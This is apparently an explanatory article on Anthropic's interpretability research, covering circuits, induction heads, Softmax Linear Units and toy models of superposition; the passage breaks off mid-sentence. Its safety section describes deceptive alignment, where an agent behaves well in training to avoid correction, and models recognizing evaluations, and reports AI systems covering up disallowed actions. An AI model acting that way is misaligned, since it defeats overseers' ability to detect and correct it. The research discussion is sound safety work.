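# Anthropic's interpretability program: from neuron circuits to dictionary learning and attribution graphs

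## Neurons, features and circuits, and why Anthropic wanted to read them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A neural network consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic steps, governed by numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on examples. A language model, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of a text.

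Anyone with a model's weights can repeat its arithmetic exactly, but that does not explain why the arithmetic leads to the model's behavior. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's 2023 summary for general readers, compares this problem to the one neuroscientists face, except that experiments are much easier to run. Researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

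Anthropic's interpretability team has worked on the problem since 2021. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likened the job to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team's main agenda for most of its history was to fully understand the mechanisms of these networks. In 2022 the team stated a more specific hope, which was to list every property a model represents and so rule out dangerous behavior. Much of its later work bears on whether such a list is possible.

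### From tokens to a prediction

Claude and most other large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

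The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, and at any height in the stack it is a plain sum:

residual stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

A later layer can remove earlier information only by adding its negative. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

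Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers. It goes straight from embedding to scores and can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything more requires layers, and a transformer alternates between two types.

Attention layers carry information between positions. To continue the phrase "The keys to the old house", a model needs to register at "house" that the subject was plural, and only an attention layer can bring that fact over from "keys". Each attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side. A head does three things:

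- It computes a short vector from the stream at each token: v_j = W_V x_j.
- It takes a weighted average of those vectors over the current and earlier tokens: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
- It transforms the average and adds it to the stream at position i: W_O r_i.

Training fixes the matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what the head copies. The averaging weights A_ij determine where it copies from, and the head recomputes them for each text by comparing tokens. Researchers can therefore study the two separately.

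MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. A common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. "Activation" also refers to the whole list of numbers that a layer takes on for a given input.

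A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and they all send their results through it. Elhage and colleagues expected this crowding to make the stream's vectors unusually hard to interpret. They had also made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention, and left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 paper.

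*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units like those in an MLP layer, which are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The entries of the residual stream do not count as neurons. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating the weights that read and write it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

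### Features, directions and circuits

Some neurons, but not all, stand for one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one angle. "A curve at this angle" is a feature, a property that the network represents, and the neuron's activation measures how strongly the feature is present.

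Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. The 2022 paper considers three and deliberately commits to none. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and adds that some may not correspond to any human concept. Such features would make it harder to understand a model by listing its features and reading the list.

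A feature can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network represents "this text is in French" as the direction (0.8, −0.6). With activations of (5, 0), the feature's value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4. With activations of (3, 4), it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 although both neurons are active, so someone who watched either neuron alone would get the answer wrong.

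The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks generally store features as directions and that, when several features are present, their directions add:

activation vector = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature and W₁ is its direction. The usual example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen". If "king" is the sum of a royal direction and a male one, subtracting "man" removes the male part and adding "woman" puts a female part in its place.

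There are theoretical reasons to expect features to be directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so directions are a natural format for it to use. Other formats are possible, but Elhage and colleagues think they would generally be inefficient. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Li and colleagues found a network whose features did not seem to be directions, and Neel Nanda then found another way to describe the features under which they were. That supports the hypothesis, but it also means that a representation may look linear or not depending on which features the researcher has in mind.

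A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by detecting windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues could read that rule from the weights. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neurons to the variables of a computer program and weights to its code. A reader has to know what the variables hold before the code makes sense.

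Often, however, a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these looked alike in some subtle way, and found that the neuron was responding separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

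Neurons like these are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to one thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Monosemantic neurons seemed rare in large language models, and by 2023 Bricken and colleagues had concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit for humans trying to understand a network.

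### Why behavior leaves the goal open

The main reason for this work was safety. Training rewards a model for its actions, and different goals can produce the same actions while conditions stay the same. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. Nothing else lights the lamp, and training rewards light. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can.

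In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. In another experiment they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An observer could not have predicted from its behavior in training whether it would follow color or shape.

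Better tests would have caught both errors, and better training can prevent some of them. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the researchers already knew which two goals they had to separate, and nobody has a complete list of candidate goals for a general-purpose language model. Olah said similarly in the 80,000 Hours interview that tests cover only the cases that are in the data or that someone thought to try. He worried about models that do the right thing for the wrong reasons, for instance because the underlying algorithm optimizes for reward rather than for helping.

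A model that understands its own situation poses a harder problem, which the 2019 paper calls deceptive alignment. Its example is an agent that runs five times on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B, and training corrects the agent if it goes to B in either of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, it is corrected and goes to A in the other four. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it avoids correction and can go to B in the last three. Behaving well in training is then the best strategy for an agent with the wrong goal, so passing a test is no evidence that the agent doesn't have that goal. For this to happen, the agent must have a goal that outlasts individual training updates, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to end.

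It is disputed whether real models meet all of these conditions, but there is good evidence that they can often recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Laine and colleagues in which leading models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being evaluated. Test results can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because of the test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

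However, a model that recognizes a test may not act differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models and finds at least three traits that are only weakly related. Only one of the 15 correlations between the experimental measures was statistically significant. A test result may therefore still hold in ordinary use, but the test alone cannot show that it does.

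In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared looking for deceit in a model's behavior to identifying terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers are useful but unreliable. Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world settings, and he had some sympathy for people who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing. More evidence has since emerged. In December 2026, Lindsey listed cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, as well as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Because of such incidents, investigators now regularly need to know what a model was computing when it acted, though the incidents do not show that any model has a hidden long-term goal.

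In 2021 Olah described several levels of success for interpretability, depending on how much it revealed. At best, researchers would understand everything in a powerful model and could be confident that none of it was unsafe. The 2022 hope of a complete list belongs at this level. Short of that, they might understand one aspect of the model, such as whether it is being manipulative right now. Failing that, they might catch some problems with some probability and get a second chance to fix them. Even this could be difficult with a deceptive model. The 2019 paper raises the concern that, if developers select models by their internals, that process may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

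### The team and its studies

Chris Olah spent four years at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, developing ways to visualize what image networks respond to. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues did the work on InceptionV1. He left in December 2020 and helped found Anthropic in 2021 with Amodei and other former colleagues. Amodei writes that the founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and turned it toward language models. In the 2021 interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

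The main studies, in order of date, are these:

- March 2020: Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, describe circuits of neurons in an image model.
- December 2021: Elhage and colleagues take apart small transformers that have only attention layers.
- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in very small networks.
- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features.
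- May 2024: The team extracts some 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- March 2025: Groups of researchers audit a model into which colleagues have deliberately trained a hidden goal.
- March 2025: The team traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers to individual prompts.
- May 2026: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into readable text.
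- October 2026: Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.
- December 2026: Lindsey announces the team's shift toward safety work with nearer-term uses.

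## Circuits built from neurons, 2020 to 2022

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues built their study of InceptionV1 around three claims, which they labeled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

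"Zoom In" compared its three claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive and the third was badly wrong, and the paper acknowledged that one of its own might fail too. Many researchers already doubted the paper's first claim. Some published work suggested that image networks respond mainly to texture, or to patterns people cannot see, and that other researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful.

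### Curve detectors

Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the image. Layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, has ten curve detectors. Each responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and less as the curve turns away from that angle.

Olah and colleagues proposed seven tests of whether such neurons really detect curves, and the neurons passed all of them. Four of the tests are based on a neuron's responses. Researchers can generate an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, collect photographs that activate it, show it artificial curves, or rotate a photograph and check that another neuron responds more strongly as the first responds less. The other three are based on the neuron's connections. Researchers can work out from the incoming weights how the neuron detects curves, check that later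 neurons use its output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals, and set weights by hand to see whether they produce the same behavior.

A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, describes the photograph test for a single neuron. Co-author Nick Cammarata sorted by hand more than 800 images from the whole range of activations, without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. When the neuron was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a curve in the orientation the neuron detects.

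Weak activations were harder to explain. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually only slightly. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, as a rough measure of its influence on later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labeling mistakes and noise. When they visualized what had activated the neuron, many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This supports their explanation, but the evidence that the neuron detects curves is clearly stronger at high activations than at low ones.

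InceptionV1 links a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next through a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The grid between an early curve detector and a later one at the same angle is five by five, and its large positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron is therefore most active when short pieces of curve line up along that arc. Early detectors for the opposite angle connect to the later neuron with negative weights in the same places. The pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the detector.

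Many smaller weights remained unexplained, and Olah and colleagues could not rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something else. The work was also slow, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) was a second full article on the same family of ten neurons. The family was still incomplete, because the neurons' preferred angles leave gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) identified curve features that fill such gaps and that the work on single neurons had missed.

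### A car detector, and what happened to it

Later layers combine simple features to detect objects. The car detector in layer 4c, which responds to windows above wheels, takes input from a window neuron, a car-body neuron and a wheel neuron in the previous layer.

A circuit for detecting dog heads spans four layers. Two separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads, and each suppresses the other. The pathways then join in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a much cruder method, such as checking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, could have worked.

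In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts might exist because the network never separated the two concepts, but here the network had a clean car neuron and mixed the car feature with others one layer later.

Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Photographs rarely show a car and a dog in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them. Geometry also allows it, because a space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are nearly so. *Toy Models of Superposition* developed the theory in 2022, and researchers revisited the car and dog example in 2026. If the original reading is right, someone who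 examined that layer one neuron at a time would find several dog detectors and could easily miss that the layer also represents cars.

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, that the same features recur across models. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse detail, in four families of image networks. They did not think the other two claims depended on this one. But if the claim is false, researchers would be unable to apply findings from one model to another and would have to concentrate on a few especially important models.

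### Attention heads in small language models

Language models were a harder test, because attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues therefore began *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with transformers that have one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. The output of such a model is a sum of separate paths from the input tokens to the next-token scores, so researchers can examine each path by itself.

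To get its averaging weights, a head multiplies the stream at the current position i by one matrix, which gives a query, and the stream at each position j by another, which gives a key. It then compares them:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to that token.

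In a one-layer model, each head can only apply rules that link an earlier token, the current token and the next one. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", for example, a head may raise the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices to get tables of all such rules. The tables explained some odd errors. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores where to look separately from what to predict.

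These tables describe the model about as completely as possible, but they are enormous. With a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. They knew how it worked, but it contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind. A complete list of a larger model's features could have the same drawback.

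Two-layer models can do something more powerful, because heads in the second layer read what heads in the first have written. Suppose a text mentioned "Maria Lopez" some time ago and has just reached "Maria" again. Two heads together complete the name:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it into the stream. The stream at "Lopez" now also records that the previous token was "Maria".
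2. A head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "Maria", and its keys from the information that the first head copied. The best match is at "Lopez", since that is where the previous token was "Maria".
3. The second head attends to "Lopez", copies it, and so raises the score of "Lopez" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. It completes the pattern A B … A with B, whatever A and B are. A one-layer model cannot do this the same way, because the keys in step 2 depend on the output of step 1.

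To test the explanation, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. In every induction head, the weight matrices for matching and for copying also had the mathematical signature expected from the explanation. The researchers later corrected the paper after finding a software bug that had hidden some connections. Two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug did not affect the link to the head for the previous token.

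### Induction heads and in-context learning

Most language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this in-context learning and asked how much of it comes from induction heads. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They could not trace the mechanism through the weights of large models, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token recurs, the head has to attend to the token that followed it last time and raise that token's score.

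They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly early in training, when the gap in loss between the two positions grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss). A gap of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, while one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor in-context learning.

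Individual predictions changed as expected. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the one before:

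new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The change supplies the shifted key directly, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

They also removed heads one at a time from finished models and measured the effect, a procedure known as ablation. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads. For the largest models they had no ablations. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

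| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some induction heads in large models also match patterns that are not literal repeats. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head worked across English, French and German, attending to the word in an earlier translation that corresponded to the next word. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the types of the two words. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. These are a few selected cases, so they show only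 that induction heads could explain much more than literal copying.

The main alternative explanation is that models learn to combine layers in general at that moment, and induction heads are just one result. Other combinations of heads might then produce much of the in-context learning in large models. The researchers also had only about 15 training snapshots for those models, which makes the match in timing weaker evidence. A later study of how these heads form, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, still describes the timing as an "interesting coincidence".

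Olsson and colleagues also related the result to a safety concern. Some researchers had speculated that in-context learning might involve an optimization process inside the model with its own objective. Olsson's team saw no evidence of one. This is informative for small models, where induction heads explain most in-context learning, but much less so for large ones.

### An attempt to make neurons readable

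MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the methods that worked for attention did not carry over to them. Elhage and colleagues had rewritten attention-only models so that the intermediate activations dropped out of the equations. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents this, so researchers have to know what each neuron stands for. Few neurons made sense, apart from some near the start of the network, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note added to the 2021 paper in February 2023, Olah called this the paper's biggest weakness and cited work by Black and colleagues, who had also found that typical neurons in language models were polysemantic.

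One possible solution was to train models whose neurons would be easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Many transformers use one called GeLU, which is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

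Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The effect is easiest to see with four neurons:

- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (4, 0, 0, 0).
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

A feature represented by its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favor features that line up with single neurons.

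SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greatest in larger models. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models of between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They used this version for most of their experiments and interpreted the activations from before the rescaling.

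To compare the two designs, some of the authors rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. The rater spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it was strongly active. Raters counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

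Together, SoLU and the LayerNorm raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 64 layers and some 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers did not know why the gain was smaller. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater cannot recognize in two minutes, or the method may simply work less well at that size. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the original design and the one with both changes, so some of the improvement came from the LayerNorm.

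The readable neurons gave the team its first real view of MLP layers. Many neurons in early layers reassemble words from tokens or tell apart uses of the same token. For example, separate neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Middle layers contain more abstract neurons, such as one for numbers used to count people. Neurons near the output turn words back into tokens, including one that responds to "st" by making "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers".

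However, the LayerNorm that restored performance may also have brought back the other features. It rescales every list of activations to the same size, so it can enlarge a spread-out feature that SoLU has just shrunk. To check for this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for body parts, by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with left or right. The check was informal and the author knew which examples were which, but the difference was large.

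SoLU appears to have made some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the readable neurons could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". For anyone trying to list every feature in a model, this is worse than an obviously unreadable layer, because they couldn't tell from the list that it was incomplete.

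The scoring method had the same weakness because it used only the strongest activations, whereas the study of curve detectors had sampled the whole range. The researchers later added a caveat to the paper. Further experiments had made them doubt that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active has only that meaning across its whole range, at least in models designed to make strong activations easy to interpret. They no longer considered the measure a good guide for designing models.

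The experiment was more useful as evidence about why neurons are polysemantic. Performance fell when the design discouraged features from sharing neurons, and recovered once the LayerNorm made sharing possible again. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations, though only circumstantial. The result also suggested that separating features during training makes a model perform worse, which strengthened the case for leaving the model's design unchanged and trying to find the features after training.

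## Toy Models of Superposition, 2022

The experiments with Softmax Linear Units gave only indirect evidence of superposition, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare its neurons with. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data. They chose the features, so they could see from the weights whether and how a network represented each one.

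"Toy Models of Superposition" tests the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network whose features have overlapping directions simulates a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction can seem slightly active too. Interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, or rarely active, because two sparse features are seldom active at the same time.

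Elhage and colleagues think language has many sparse features. For instance, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. Large language models also contain information about people who are not very prominent. There are presumably more of these people than the models have neurons, so the models could not have a separate neuron for each person.

### The experiment

An input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

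h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that feature i gets in the hidden space. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b adds an adjustable constant, or bias, for each feature. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Importance stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear version without the ReLU.

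The first runs had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other 15. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model represented more than five of them, at first by placing less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At high sparsity, even the most important features shared their dimensions. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results.

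### Why the ReLU makes room

The loss of the linear model behaves like a sum of two terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first term, which the researchers call feature benefit, shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The second term, interference, grows whenever two directions overlap, positively or negatively. In a linear model, representing a sixth feature in five dimensions never reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second.

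The ReLU changes the second term. If only feature i is active, with a value of 1, the interference becomes:

Σ_(j≠i) I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

When two feature directions point away from each other, W_i · W_j is negative, so the ReLU replaces it with zero and the interference causes no error. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. Further errors arise when several features are active at once, but this is rare when features are sparse.

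*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and is independently active with probability p. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, when h is 0 and both seem absent. The expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and always reporting the other as 0 gives an error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

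A linear readout of the same number can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A linear readout may therefore score poorly on a feature even though the network's next layer could recover it well.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions. When all five features were always active, the model represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

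A pentagon is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447. Neighboring directions are 72° apart, so their overlap is 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447. The other pairs are 144° apart, so their overlap is 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the model computes:

- feature 1: 1.447 − 0.447 = 1
- features 2 and 5, its neighbors: 0.447 − 0.447 = 0
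- features 3 and 4: −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU replaces with 0

The recovery is exact, although there are five features in two dimensions. It fails when two features are active together:

| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbors) | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbors) | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the output is 0 for both active features and 0.447 for feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs have two or more active features. If each is active half the time, 81% do, which would make the pentagon a very poor choice.

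These numbers are an illustration, not the solution that the researchers' models learned. Recovery is exact only for a value of 1. If a single feature were active with a value of 0.5, it would be recovered as about 0.28, and any value below 0.31 would be recovered as 0. Training has to balance errors over the whole range from 0 to 1.

Models with more dimensions can handle more active features at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves how many for features that are either 0 or 1, where success means only identifying which features are active. With d dimensions, n features and well-spread directions, a model almost always succeeds on random inputs if the number of active features is well below d / log n. Success on every possible input can be guaranteed only up to around the square root of d active features. The biases in the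 proofs are negative, as in the trained toy models, because a negative bias cancels the small false signals that interference adds to inactive features.

One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, where the overlap between any two directions has magnitude 1/7. The paper's formula guarantees that any three active features can be recovered. Some larger sets can also be recovered, including one of six that the paper shows.

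An attacker may be able to exploit the gap between a model's typical and worst-case errors. Many small changes to an input, each along a direction that overlaps slightly with the same feature, can add up to a large error. When Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with changes up to a tenth of the size of an average input, the damage more than tripled as superposition formed. They were reluctant to say how much superposition explains attacks on real networks, for which there are other good theories.

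### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

The toy model can drop a feature, give it its own dimension, or make it share a dimension with other features. To see what determines the outcome, the researchers trained models with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. The outcomes fell into separate regions with mostly sharp boundaries, and a calculation comparing three candidate solutions produced similar regions.

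Tom McGrath of DeepMind then exactly solved a version without biases. He found that one of the boundaries was gradual and that the original calculation had missed a region where both features are important and frequently active. In that region, the model represents them in nearly the same direction and confuses them.

With more dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

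D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a shape:

- ¾: tetrahedra, with four features in three dimensions
- ⅔: triangles, with three features in two dimensions
- ½: opposite pairs
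- ⅖: pentagons
- ⅜: square antiprisms, with eight features in three dimensions

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons on a sphere would spread out. The shapes are at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape.

The shapes distort when features differ in frequency. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two opposite pairs without the rare feature. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, but could merge into one when the model had too few dimensions for both. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably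 in part a quirk of their model.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model at a much larger scale. They used 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one that the model represented and one that it almost entirely dropped, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the researchers increased the width (the number of hidden dimensions), the represented share rose continuously until it reached 100%. With n features, of which E are active on average, the width needed to represent them all grows roughly as:

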